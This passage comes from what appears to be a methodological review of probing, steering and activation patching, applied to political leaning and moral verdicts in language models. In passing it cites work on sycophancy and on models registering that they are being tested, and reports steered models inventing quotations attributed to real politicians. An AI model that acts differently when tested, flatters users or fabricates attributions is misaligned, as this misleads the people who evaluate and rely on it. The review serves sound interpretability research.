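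Tam describes an abstract political representation forming as the layers progress, but some of the rise in the probe's score probably has a simpler cause. Before the first layer, the vector at the last token contains only that token, perhaps a full stop or part of a link, which carries little or no information about party. The probe can improve only as attention brings in information from the rest of the tweet. A classifier that only counts words would show how much of the 0.935 requires a language model. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model has seen test questions in training, requires researchers to report this kind of control, using the strongest classifier they can build from surface differences between the texts, as well as a probe trained on random labels.

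When Tam asked the model directly for each author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time. The difference between this figure and the probe's AUC of 0.935 doesn't measure hidden knowledge, because accuracy depends on where the model draws the line between its two answers and AUC doesn't. A model that ranked every tweet correctly but always answered "Democrat" would have an AUC of 1 and an accuracy of about 50%. If each party's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, an AUC of 0.935 corresponds to an accuracy of about 86% with the best dividing line, which is a fairer figure to compare with 64.4%.

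The probe also learned from about 150,000 labelled tweets in each fold, while the model was given none. Showing the model labelled examples in the prompt would make the comparison fairer. Computing an AUC from the probabilities it assigns to "Republican" and "Democrat" would also remove the effect of a badly placed cutoff.

By the rough calculation in the previous section, tweets without partisan content explain only part of the gap. Either many of the tweets the model got wrong contain political clues, or the probe uses clues unrelated to politics, such as signs of who wrote the tweet.

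Tam concludes that the model encodes more partisan information than it reports, and that it uses this information implicitly in its framing and tone. The first conclusion is plausible, subject to the doubt about authors. A probe can't establish the second, because training a probe doesn't involve examining what the model writes.

### Why a trained probe beats a difference of averages

Tam also tried a simple direction at layer 18, the average activation for Republican tweets minus the average for Democratic ones. Its AUC was only 0.715. The trained probe also uses a single direction, so the gap in AUC shows that the two methods found different directions. This can happen even when the parties differ along only one dimension, so the low AUC doesn't establish Tam's inference that the partisan representation must have several dimensions.

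Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. The Republican average is (1, 0) and the Democratic average is (−1, 0), so the difference is (2, 0) and only the first number depends on party. Within each party, both numbers have a variance of 4 and their covariance is 3.6, so they tend to rise and fall together, perhaps because both reflect how angry the tweet is.

The difference of averages points along (1, 0) and ignores the second number. A trained probe can do better, because the second number reveals how much of the first is anger. With these figures, the best direction is (1, −0.9): take the first number and subtract 0.9 times the second. The variance of that score within a party is

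4 + 0.9² × 4 − 2 × 0.9 × 3.6 = 0.76

If the activations in each party are normally distributed, the AUC is Φ(gap / (√2 × spread)). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the gap is the distance between the parties' average scores, and the spread is the standard deviation within a party.

| Direction | Gap | Spread | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.76 |
| Trained probe, (1, −0.9) | 2 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

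The subtraction leaves the gap unchanged and removes more than half of the spread, so correlated noise alone produces a difference close to Tam's. Real activations have thousands of correlated coordinates, which gives a trained probe plenty of noise to cancel. Hu and colleagues found similar differences between the two methods in several of their models.

Testing for further dimensions by removing the probe's direction and training a second probe on what is left can also mislead. In the example, removing (1, −0.9) leaves the direction (0.9, 1), along which the parties still differ with an AUC of 0.63, although there is only one partisan dimension. Removing the difference of averages instead leaves only the second number, which contains no information about party. Separate labels, for instance for economic and social positions, would provide better evidence for several dimensions.

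The trained direction is better for reading political leaning, but not necessarily for other purposes. The −0.9 in the example cancels noise and doesn't correspond to any difference between the parties. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) wanted to change models' answers rather than classify texts, so they used differences of averages at each attention head, which earlier work had found more effective for that purpose than probe weights.

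### Memorised names

A probe on prompts like "In 2019, Elizabeth Warren said that" may detect only what the model has stored about Elizabeth Warren, since DW-NOMINATE scores are public and probably appear in the training data. One can test for this by giving the model the same names in a task without political content and checking whether the probes still work. The result for news outlets doesn't rule this out, because the model may have stored Fox News's reputation.

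Kim and colleagues anticipated the objection and applied the lawmaker probes, token by token, to essays that the models wrote on issues such as immigration and abortion, using prompts that named no politician. The probe on one attention head in Mistral gave liberal readings for a passage on the benefits of immigration and conservative readings for text describing abortion as the intentional termination of a human life. The direction therefore seems to respond to political content as well as to names. But the team chose these examples and left a systematic evaluation to later work.

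The absolute readings are harder to trust. Averaged over 90 essays per model, they were slightly conservative for all three models (0.05 for Llama 2 and Vicuna, 0.14 for Mistral). Yet GPT-4o rated other texts that the same models had written, without any intervention, as liberal on average. This may be because the prompts differed, or the probe's zero point may shift between politicians' names and essays. If it does shift, the probe can be used to compare two passages but not to tell which side of the centre a model is on.

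### Topic or style in place of stance

Probes trained on real texts have a different problem. Suppose Republicans tweet more about border security than Democrats do. A probe could then give one point for a Republican stance and half a point for mentioning the border:

| Tweet | Score |
|---|---|
| Republican, about the border | 1.5 |
| Republican, about something else | 1 |
| Democrat, about the border | 0.5 |
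| Democrat, about something else | 0 |

Every Republican tweet scores above every Democratic one, so the AUC is 1, but changing the topic moves the score half as much as changing the party does. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) makes the general argument and then measures the size of the effect in practice.

Klein trained many probes on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a restaurant review praised the service. In the training data, opinions on food and service agreed 90% of the time. Klein then tested the probes on reviews that people had rewritten to change only the opinion of the food. Among the Qwen probes whose AUC was statistically equivalent to the best, these rewrites moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the distance between good-service and bad-service reviews. For Gemma the range was 25% to 63%. A probe's accuracy didn't reliably predict this problem,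 since across Klein's datasets more accurate probes were sometimes less sensitive to the irrelevant attribute and sometimes more.

The correlation in the training data matters most. In ordinary reviews, whether a reviewer writes in the first person has nothing to do with sentiment. When Klein selected training reviews so that the two were correlated, adding or removing an "I" shifted the sentiment score by 11% to 22% of the distance between the classes in Qwen. Training on balanced data removed most of this systematic shift. The restaurant reviews were a partial exception, because the directions for food and service are similar in these models.

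A researcher training a political probe could control for topic by including equal numbers of Republican and Democratic tweets on each one. Hu and colleagues did something similar by having GPT-4o write left-leaning and right-leaning statements about the same headlines. Their method doesn't control for style, because a probe could still learn how GPT-4o tends to phrase each side.

If balancing isn't possible, one can test the probe on cases where topic and party conflict, such as Democrats discussing the border and Republicans discussing voting rights. In Klein's hardest case, probes for toxic comments failed this test badly. The most accurate ones ranked harmless comments about Muslims or LGBTQ people as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither. Choosing probes by their performance on conflicting cases, instead of by overall accuracy, reduced sensitivity to the irrelevant attribute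 wherever that sensitivity was large. In Klein's main datasets, it lowered AUC by at most 0.012 on average.

A probe's direction can also depend on the wording of the prompts used to find it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built 36 directions for whether a model registers that someone is testing it, each from a different pair of prompt wordings around identical tasks. Two directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for two from different wordings. Collecting more examples with one wording would never reveal this dependence. Noël's directions were differences between average activations, and the concept wasn't political, so the figures may not carry over to political probes. Kim and colleagues trained their probes on a single template, but the concern is less serious in their case because the probes also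 worked with the somewhat different template for news outlets.

### The same authors in training and test

Every tweet by a given senator has the same party label, so a probe can succeed by recognising the senator if their tweets appear in both the training and test sets. Tam's dataset has a few hundred tweets per member on average. Tam describes five-fold cross-validation but doesn't mention grouping tweets by member. Under a random split, most of Rand Paul's yearly "Happy Festivus" tweets would be in the training set, and the probe could classify the rest as Republican without detecting anything political.

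Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) met this problem earlier with news articles. For *We Can Detect Your Bias*, they collected 34,737 articles from 73 outlets, with each article rated individually as left, centre or right. Only 3% of the articles had a different rating from their outlet, so a classifier could do nearly as well by recognising the outlet as by understanding the article. The team removed the names of authors and outlets from the texts and split the data in two ways. Both splits used the same 1,200 test articles from 12 outlets, but only one allowed other articles from those outlets into the training set. The experiments confirmed that classifiers which learn an outlet's style fail on outlets they haven't been trained on. For tweets, the equivalent is to hold out all the tweets by some members of Congress and measure how far the AUC falls.

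A control task can show whether a probe is able to recognise authors. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the method in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, for probes that identify parts of speech in an older language model called ELMo. They gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising each word's tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on the real tags is much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

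*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives the resulting measure as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one looks best. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points). A curve of AUC by layer, like Tam's, could be misleading in the same way if authors are easier to recognise in some layers than in others.

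For the tweets, one would assign each member of Congress a random party, label all of that member's tweets with it, and train the probe on a random split. An AUC well above 0.5 would mean that the probe can identify authors. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for activations from different points in a chain of reasoning. All activations from the same point get one random label, so a probe can predict the label only by detecting the position.

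Kim and colleagues' shuffled scores look similar, but they test how well a probe can do by luck, not by memorisation. Each lawmaker appears in only one prompt, so memorising a lawmaker's shuffled score doesn't help a probe with the lawmakers in the other half. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, similarly argues that control tasks guard against memorised links between words and labels, and are of no use where a probe couldn't exploit such links.

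A probe that relies on topic can also be highly selective, because topic predicts the real party labels but not random ones. High selectivity is therefore weaker evidence that the representation encodes the property itself than the survey suggests.

### Information that is present but unused

A probe can pass all these tests and still detect something that has no effect on what the model writes. The model may compute an author's party as a by-product, or it may copy the information to places where no later step uses it. The probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the information, so one has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

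Kim and colleagues' results suggest that an attention head can predict political leaning without having much influence on the model's text. One head in layer 26 of Llama 2 predicted lawmakers' ideology scores with a correlation of 0.84, nearly as well as the best head in the model. Altering the most predictive heads in layers 1 to 21 changed the political slant of the model's text as intended, but altering those from layer 22 onwards had almost no effect.

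A linear probe can also fail when the model does represent political leaning. The failure shows only that no single direction at that token and layer predicts the label. The information may be available at another token, or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

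## Testing a direction by steering the model's output

Because a probe can detect information that the model never uses, researchers also shift the activations along a direction while the model generates text, and compare that text with the unchanged model's.

### Adding and removing a direction

Let h be an activation and v a direction of length 1. To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction:

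h′ = h + αv

The size of α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets the side. To remove the direction (ablation), the researcher subtracts the activation's own component along it:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

In the first section's invented example, the partisan direction is (0.6, 0.8), and Republican text scores higher along it. An activation of (2, 1) has a projection of 2 onto this direction. Adding three times the direction to the activation gives (3.8, 3.4), which has a projection of 5. Removing the direction from the original activation gives (0.8, −0.6), which has a projection of 0. Neither operation changes the part of the activation at right angles to the direction.

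Kim and colleagues steered attention heads instead of the residual stream. They added ασθ to each chosen head's output, where θ is the vector of probe weights for that head and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations. They did this at 16 to 96 heads at once, for every token the model generated.

The choice of layer is a trade-off. Tam steered at layer 18 of 32 because a push at the last layer leaves no later computation to act on it, while at layer 14 the partisan direction had only just become stable. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) steers a non-political behaviour in a much deeper model and uses layer 40 for a similar reason, since half the network comes after it. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, instead tried every layer on validation data and chose layer 13 for Llama 2 7B Chat and layer 21 for Qwen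 1.5 14B Chat. *From Behavior to Mechanism* also includes an unsteered run (α = 0) and always generates the most probable token, so chance can't account for a difference between steered and unsteered text.

To judge the output, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each essay on a seven-point scale from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. They checked the ratings by asking three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans to rate 21 of the essays. GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with the average human ratings (an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). But all 21 essays came from Llama 2, so the check doesn't cover the other two models.

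### How large a push is

The value of α is hard to interpret without comparing it with the spread of projections on ordinary text. In Tam's data, the average Republican and Democratic tweets are 1.94 standard deviations apart along the partisan direction. A push of about two standard deviations would move an average Democratic tweet to the position of the average Republican one. A push of 20 standard deviations would move it to a region that ordinary text almost never reaches. The later layers would then receive inputs unlike any in training, and their output might reveal little about how the model handles a normal political sentence.

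Tam reports pushes of 15–30% of the activation's length. If activations were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, the typical component along any one direction would be 1/√4096 of the length, or about 1.6%. Tam's pushes would then be roughly 10 to 19 standard deviations, or five to ten times the distance between the parties. Real activations are far from even, so this estimate could be well off, but the true figure would be easy to measure.

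Gurgurov and colleagues scaled their direction to length 1 and multiplied it by the standard deviation of the projections. Their main setting of α = 25 therefore shifts each of 256 heads by 25 standard deviations. Kim and colleagues' formula doesn't scale the probe weights to length 1, so α = 20 shifts a head by a different amount in their study than in Gurgurov and colleagues' multilingual study.

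*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, under realistic assumptions, steering almost always produces activations that no prompt could have produced. This is a weaker objection to steering than it may seem, because prompts are made of discrete tokens, so even a tiny push will usually land between the activations that prompts can produce. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish a mild push from an extreme one, as the comparison with ordinary spread does.

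Increasing the steering strength also stops helping at some point. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) steered models towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits and impersonations of public figures, and found that as the strength increased, the targeted behaviour became more pronounced and then less. Testing a direction at only one strength can therefore make it look ineffective when it would work at another.

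### Steering political essays

Kim and colleagues asked their three models to write essays on nine issues, such as abortion, gun control and free speech. They used seven steering strengths, from −30 (liberal) to 30 (conservative), and steered six different numbers of heads. Each model wrote one essay per issue for every combination of strength and number of heads, for a total of 1,134.

When the team steered 64 or more heads, the correlation between steering strength and rated slant was 0.607 for Llama 2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. Squaring these figures suggests that steering strength accounts for a little over a third of the variation in ratings for Llama 2 and about 15% for the other two. The effect was weaker with fewer heads. Steering worked most reliably on immigration and abortion and least reliably on free speech and trust in science. The team suggests this is perhaps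 because people's stances vary less on those last two issues.

With a conservative push of 20, Llama 2 wrote that immigration policy should rest on freedom and liberty rather than "socialism or globalism". With the same push, its essay on same-sex marriage contradicted itself, first affirming that people should be able to marry someone of their choice regardless of gender, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman. The push seems to have added a conservative position without removing the one the model would have taken anyway.

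The direction also worked on events that Llama 2 couldn't have read about. The team gave the model neutral summaries of the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 nuclear energy law, and of the 2023 strike by American car workers. The correlations were 0.479 and 0.470, each based on only 21 essays. In the team's examples for the nuclear law, the model supported the law whichever way it was steered, but its reasons changed. It cited marginalised communities and the climate when steered in the liberal direction, and energy security and dependence on Russia and China when steered in the conservative direction. This is hard to explain if the direction only retrieves memorised slogans about familiar issues.

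When the steering strength exceeded 30 in either direction, GPT-4o rated fewer than 40% of each model's essays as coherent. At −50, Mistral's essay on abortion ended by repeating "or are not able to work" over and over.

### The best layer to read and the best layer to steer

Kim and colleagues found that attention heads in the later layers of Llama 2 predicted ideology well, but steering them barely affected the text. The correlation between steering strength and the text's political slant was −0.022 for layers 22–32, compared with 0.540 for layers 1–21.

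Gurgurov and colleagues' most accurate probe was also on a late head, at layer 30 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. It separated liberal from conservative statements with 90% accuracy. A researcher who went by probe accuracy alone would intervene there, with almost no layers left to act on the change. The team steered 256 heads across the network together but never steered layer 30 alone, so their results don't show how much that layer contributed. Kim and colleagues' result suggests that layer 30 may have contributed very little.

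*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) makes a more direct comparison for another property, whether Llama 3 8B Instruct is about to agree with the user. Probes predicted this with an AUC of 0.81 at layer 8 and 0.72 at layer 24. Steering had its largest effect at layer 8 and a negligible effect at layer 24.

The model may still use the information at a late layer even if adding the direction there doesn't change the output. The residual stream usually grows in magnitude with depth, so the same addition changes it proportionally less, and the next word may already be largely determined by then.

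### Reversed stances and invented quotations

Tam steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 150 prompts, most of them unfinished sentences about contested issues, and described three patterns in the results. Tam illustrates the patterns with examples but gives no success rate.

Steering sometimes reversed the model's stance. When pushed left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with a promise of comprehensive coverage for every American, and when pushed right, it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers". In other cases, steering changed the register. The model described Bernie Sanders as representing the progressive wing of the Democratic Party after a leftward push and "the radical left" after a rightward one.

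The third pattern was that the model made up statements and attributed them to real people, usually ones on the appropriate political side. The "nightmare" line, for example, came with a made-up quotation from the Republican congressman Mo Brooks and an invented estimate of the tax increase. Tam concludes that the direction encodes who speaks for which side. But removing the direction also produced an invented byline, so disturbing the model in any way may cause some of the fabrication. Steering with a random direction of the same length would show how much.

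Two of Tam's five main examples don't fit the intended direction well. On repealing Obamacare, the leftward and rightward pushes both produced opposition to repeal, which is the liberal position. Tam counts this as a change of register because the leftward version quotes a Democratic senator and the rightward one cites medical associations. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, an idea popular mainly on the left, the output's stance moved the wrong way. The leftward push produced a warning of a "grave threat" to democracy, attributed to Barack Obama, while the rightward push produced a muddled argument that 13 seats would be constitutional.

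Steering along the direction also changed the model's answers to some prompts that didn't mention politics. When asked for the best places to move to, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and similar cities when steered right. Its answers about which car to buy or how to power a home showed no clear partisan shift.

### Why removing the direction did not give neutral text

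If the model's partisanship lay along this one direction, removing the direction should have left neutral text. It did for Bernie Sanders, about whom the model wrote a plain biographical sentence. But the model continued "Medicare for All would" with "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", a conservative framing, and its text on Obamacare still leaned left. *The Neutral Mask*, another paper by the same author, reports that the same model continued the Medicare sentence neutrally without intervention. If the two set-ups are comparable, removing the partisan direction made the Medicare continuation more partisan.

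Tam offers three explanations, which could all be true:

- The lean may not lie along any single direction, because the training text or the preferences of human raters spread it throughout the model's weights.
- Partisanship may occupy several dimensions, of which the probe found only the main one.
- Later layers may rebuild the partisan signal after layer 18 from other information in the stream.

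These explanations predict different things. If later layers rebuild the signal, removing the direction at every layer from 18 onwards should work better than removing it once. If partisanship has several dimensions, removing several directions should help. If neither change helps, the first explanation becomes more plausible.

The method itself could also be at fault. A trained probe's direction is partly chosen to cancel noise, and as the worked example in the previous section showed, removing it can leave a partisan difference behind even when there is only one partisan dimension. In addition, a projection of zero need not be politically neutral. Suppose Democratic tweets average 3 along the direction and Republican tweets average 5. Setting the projection to zero would then place every text well beyond the average Democrat. To make it neutral, one would have to set it to the midpoint,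 4:

h′ = h − (h·v − 4)v

By Tam's description, the removal set the projection to zero.

### Transfer to other tasks

If a direction represents ideology in general, it should affect more than essays. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) tested Kim and colleagues' method on three other tasks.

In the first test, models labeled each of 240 political statements as leaning liberal or conservative. GPT-4o-mini had written the statements in the names of 40 members of Congress. The table gives the correlation between the strength of the push and the average label. A negative figure means a leftward push made the model label more statements conservative, as if it were judging them from further left.

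| Model | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

Each correlation is calculated from seven averages, one for each strength, so it has to exceed about 0.75 in either direction to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level. The two figures whose sign differs from the rest of their row, −0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.35 for Qwen, are both too weak to meet this threshold, so the sign flips within a model may be noise. The contrast between Llama 3.1 and the other two models is better supported. Zhang suggests that Llama 3.1 represents its own position and the slant of a text along the same axis. A simpler possibility is that pushing that model leftward only makes the word "liberal" more likely.

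The second task was to say who a liberal or a conservative would vote for, Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Steering mostly failed. In all three models, the liberal persona chose Biden almost regardless of steering, which isn't surprising when the prompt names the voter's ideology. The conservative persona's votes shifted as expected in Llama 3.1 and hardly at all in Qwen, while in Llama 2, steering towards the conservative side increased its votes for Biden. Zhang left out strengths of ±30 because they often produced incoherent answers.

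Llama 2's third task was to rewrite the 240 statements in neutral language. GPT-5 rated the rewrites as further left when the model was steered left and further right when it was steered right. In Zhang's example, steering left turned a sentence about transgender students' privacy into one about "systemic oppression", while steering right produced a version that became incoherent.

The direction therefore affects tasks other than the one used to find it, but its effect on essays doesn't reliably predict even the sign of its effect on other tasks.

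### Transfer to other languages

Gurgurov and colleagues built their directions from English statements and applied them while Llama 3.1 8B took the Political Compass test in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. Scores moved towards the intended side in all five languages, which suggests that the model's representations of political differences are partly shared across these languages.

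Steering made many more answers unusable outside English. In English, an average of at most 1.4 of the 62 answers per test were unusable at any reported strength. In Turkish, steering in the liberal direction at α = 25 left 33 unusable, up from fewer than one before steering. In Romanian, steering in the conservative direction at α = 30 left 37 unusable, more than half the test.

Valid answers to every question can still mislead, because strong steering that made a model pick the same option every time would also move its position on the compass. The team checked that the unsteered models varied their answers, and the steered models need the same check.

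Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, aimed to steer two seven-billion-parameter models, one from Mistral and one from DeepSeek, towards neutrality rather than to one side. Separate directions for each language gave uneven results, with the worst in Asian languages with little training data. The team then rotated each language's activations to match the English ones as closely as possible and used one shared direction. They also steered less strongly when the model's next-word prediction was uncertain. This worked better, especially in the Asian languages.

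On their scale from −10 (left and libertarian) to 10 (right and authoritarian), the mean stance changed as follows:

| Language | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| English | −1.10 | −0.37 |
| Persian | −2.17 | −0.68 |
| Portuguese | −2.49 | −0.78 |
| Xhosa | 2.02 | 0.73 |
| Zulu | 2.62 | 0.90 |

In each of these languages, the score shrank to about a third and kept its sign. A push towards one political side would have moved the left-leaning and right-leaning languages in the same direction. The confidence intervals also narrowed by about a third to a half, so the scores of individual answers must have moved closer to zero too. Since the scores depend on how confidently a classifier could identify a stance, steering may mainly have made the answers vaguer. A developer might want vaguer answers, but this result is weak evidence that the method corrected a political direction.

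### Why steering fails on some prompts

The failures in these political studies fit a wider pattern. Tan and colleagues measured steering one prompt at a time on 40 multiple-choice datasets about models' behaviour and personality. Each question had one answer that showed the trait in question and one that didn't. The team computed the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, before it converted the scores into probabilities:

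m = score of the trait answer − score of the other answer

They added between −1.5 and 1.5 times the steering vector, plotted m against this multiplier and fitted a straight line, whose slope they call steerability. A slope of 1 means adding the vector once raises m by 1, and a negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

Averages can hide such reversals. If half of the prompts have a slope of 1 and the other half a slope of −0.6, the average is 0.2, which looks like a weak success even though steering backfires on half of the prompts. In several of the datasets, nearly half of the prompts moved the wrong way. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that 29–43% of samples moved the wrong way, depending on the type of prompt used to build the vector, even though the average effect was positive.

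Some of the variation has nothing to do with the trait. Tan and colleagues balanced how often the trait answer was "A" or "B" in the examples they used to build their vectors. Steering still worked much better in some datasets when the trait answer was "B", and in others when it was "A", so balancing the examples evidently isn't enough to prevent this bias.

A researcher can partly predict whether a steering vector will be reliable. Each training pair gives a difference between two activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. If the differences point in widely varying directions, their average may describe none of the pairs well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found across 36 datasets that steering was more reliable when the differences pointed in more similar directions, and also when the positive and negative examples were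 better separated along the vector.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, however, found that separation didn't predict steering success across its 50 behaviours. The two studies may disagree because they tested different behaviours and measured success differently, but good separation alone doesn't reliably predict that steering will work. Agreement between the individual differences looks like a more useful check, and it takes very little computation.

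Scattered differences may mean that no single direction suits every prompt. *Curveball Steering* (2026) divided one dataset's activations into clusters and found that the best direction for a cluster often differed substantially from the overall one. *IDEEA* (2026) chooses a direction for each input based on its activation, which worked better than a fixed direction in several tasks, including steering towards a political side.

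A small part of the vector can also do disproportionate harm. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in which small changes affect the model's behaviour especially abruptly. In every condition they tested, steering along these directions alone moved 53–100% of cases the wrong way. Yet removing them from an ordinary steering vector typically shortened it by less than 3% and barely changed its direction (cosine similarity above 0.974).

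None of the political studies reports the share of prompts on which steering moved the output the wrong way. Kim and colleagues' correlations and the shifts in Political Compass scores are averages, and they could be this size even if steering had the reverse effect on many prompts, as it did in Tam's Supreme Court example.

### What a successful steer proves

Successful steering shows that changing the activations along a direction can change the output, for that model, layer and strength. If a random direction of the same length has no such effect, the result is specific to the direction and not just due to disturbing the model. The essay experiments give fairly good evidence of this kind for political directions, because the essays slanted one way when the direction was added and the other way when it was subtracted, in three models and on events new to one of them.

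Even if steering along a direction changes a model's output, the model may not use that direction when it isn't being steered, because similar text can arise in different ways. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) examined how an instruction in the prompt changes a model's activations, and found large changes at some tokens and hardly any at others. Popular steering methods don't reproduce this pattern, so they can produce text similar to an instructed model's without imitating what the instruction does inside the model.

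If a model writes a conservative essay after being steered to the right, the essay shows only that the model can produce conservative arguments, not that the model itself leans conservative. An essay written in a conservative persona would show the same thing.

Testing whether the model's default leaning depends on the direction would require a neutral prompt and changes within the ordinary range of projections. If unsteered essays lean liberal, for instance, moving their projections to the midpoint between the parties should bring the ratings closer to the centre, while an equally large change along a random direction should not. Tigges and colleagues came closer to such a test for sentiment when they found that removing their direction made the model much worse at classifying reviews. For partisanship, the nearest equivalent is Tam's removal experiment, which had mixed results.

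## Finding the components behind a moral verdict with activation patching

Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations on one prompt with activations it computed on another, whereas steering adds a vector the researcher has constructed. Researchers can patch the output of a single attention head or neuron to find out whether that component changes the answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes the method as a variant of causal mediation analysis, the study of the intermediate steps through which a cause has its effect.

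### Two runs and one copied output

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, patched minimal pairs such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally" and the same prompt with "Mocking" instead of "Comforting". They condensed the model's next-word probabilities into one score:

S = total probability of 14 positive words − total probability of 14 negative words

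The positive words include "acceptable", "right" and "good", and the negative ones include "unacceptable", "wrong" and "bad". If S is 0.60 for comforting and −0.50 for mocking, the gap of 1.10 measures how strongly the model prefers the better version.

To patch a head, the researcher runs the model on the comforting prompt and saves that head's output at every token. The researcher then runs the mocking prompt, replaces the head's output with the saved one, and lets the rest of the model continue as usual. If S rises from −0.50 to −0.38, the head's effect on this pair is 0.12:

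effect of head h = S(mocking, with h's output copied from comforting) − S(mocking)

The researcher repeats this for each head separately, which takes 512 patched runs per pair in Llama 3.2 1B. The effects needn't add up to the gap of 1.10, because two heads may carry the same information, or one head may matter only in combination with another.

Copying outputs token by token works only if the two prompts have the same number of tokens. In about a third of the team's first 73 moral pairs, they did not. Every token after the edited words then received an output from the wrong position, and when the worse version was longer, the last token received none. In the first analysis, earlier layers seemed to feed the important heads in two different patterns, and which one appeared depended entirely on whether the worse version had more tokens.

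### What a "moral" head might respond to

Suppose copying one head's output makes the model much less critical of mocking the child. The prompt has at least three properties that could explain this effect. It describes a moral matter, calls for a judgment by some norm, and contains the word "morally". The effect alone is therefore not enough to call this a moral head.

These explanations make different predictions. A head that responds to moral content should contribute more to the verdict on mocking a child than to the verdict on ignoring one's host at a party, while a head that is used for normative judgment in general should contribute equally to both. If a head responds only to the word "morally", its contribution should largely disappear when the prompt ends in "is" instead.

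Psychologists disagree similarly about people. Some treat moral judgment as a domain of its own, and others treat it as one use of a general capacity to evaluate conduct. Liga and colleagues take no side in this debate, but they use its distinctions to build their comparisons.

They studied 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Seven were base models and seven were their post-trained versions, and the results were much the same for both groups. In each model, they first searched for heads with a larger average effect on the 73 moral pairs than on 32 control pairs about neutral matters, such as the weather in Paris in summer and in winter. They kept the ten heads with the largest differences and called them the located heads.

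### Why raw effects mislead

By the obvious test, nearly everything in these models is moral. In Llama 3.2 1B, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on moral pairs than on controls. The reason is that the effects of all heads together were larger on the moral pairs, as in this invented model with three heads:

| Head | Effect on moral pairs | Effect on controls | Share on moral pairs | Share on controls |
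|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 60% | 60% |
| B | 0.15 | 0.05 | 30% | 30% |
| C | 0.05 | 0.017 | 10% | 10% |

Each head has three times the effect on moral pairs, so a comparison of raw effects would label all three as moral. Yet the heads divide the work in exactly the same way for both kinds of pair. Liga and colleagues therefore converted effects into shares:

share of head h on a pair = |effect of h| / sum of |effects| over all heads

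In Llama 3.2 1B, the average head had 2.25 times as much effect on moral pairs as on controls. In the base version of Qwen 2.5 3B, the factor was 16. Converting each head's effect to a share of the total removes this overall difference and much of the apparent specialisation. The head that stood out most in Llama 3.2 1B had 4.6 times as much raw effect on moral pairs as on controls, but only 2.4 times the share.

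If moral content increased the effect of every head, shares would hide the increase because they divide each head's effect by the total. A pilot study in Llama 3.2 1B is evidence against such an increase. It replaced the neutral controls with 81 pairs about other norms, such as manners and prudence, that also ended in "is morally" and used the same answer words. The average raw effect on moral pairs was then only 1.03 times the effect on the new controls.

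### Mismatched controls and reused pairs

The pilot also exposed a problem with the controls. A prompt about the weather in Paris ended in "is typically" and had answer words like "warm" and "cold", so it differed from a moral prompt in its ending and answer words as well as its subject. Any of these differences could have produced the factor of 2.25, and the pilot's results can't separate them. A researcher who compared only these two sets would have counted all three differences as moral content.

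Like probes, the chosen heads need testing on fresh examples, because some of them stand out partly by luck. Even without luck, the heads' shares of the effect always differ somewhat between two sets of prompts. In the pilot, 210 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger share on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms. Heads chosen for their shares on moral prompts will therefore tend to have slightly larger shares on new moral prompts than on prompts about other norms, whatever they respond to.

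The remedy is to select heads on each kind of pair and compare the results. Liga and colleagues chose ten heads on a random half of a new set of moral pairs and tested them on the other half, then did the same with pairs about other norms. With "morally" in the prompt, the heads chosen on moral pairs had a share 1.04 times as large on unseen moral pairs as on pairs about other norms. The heads chosen on other norms had a share 1.01 times as large on pairs about those norms as on moral pairs. Without "morally", these ratios were 0.99 and 1.12, so the heads chosen on other norms were more specialised.

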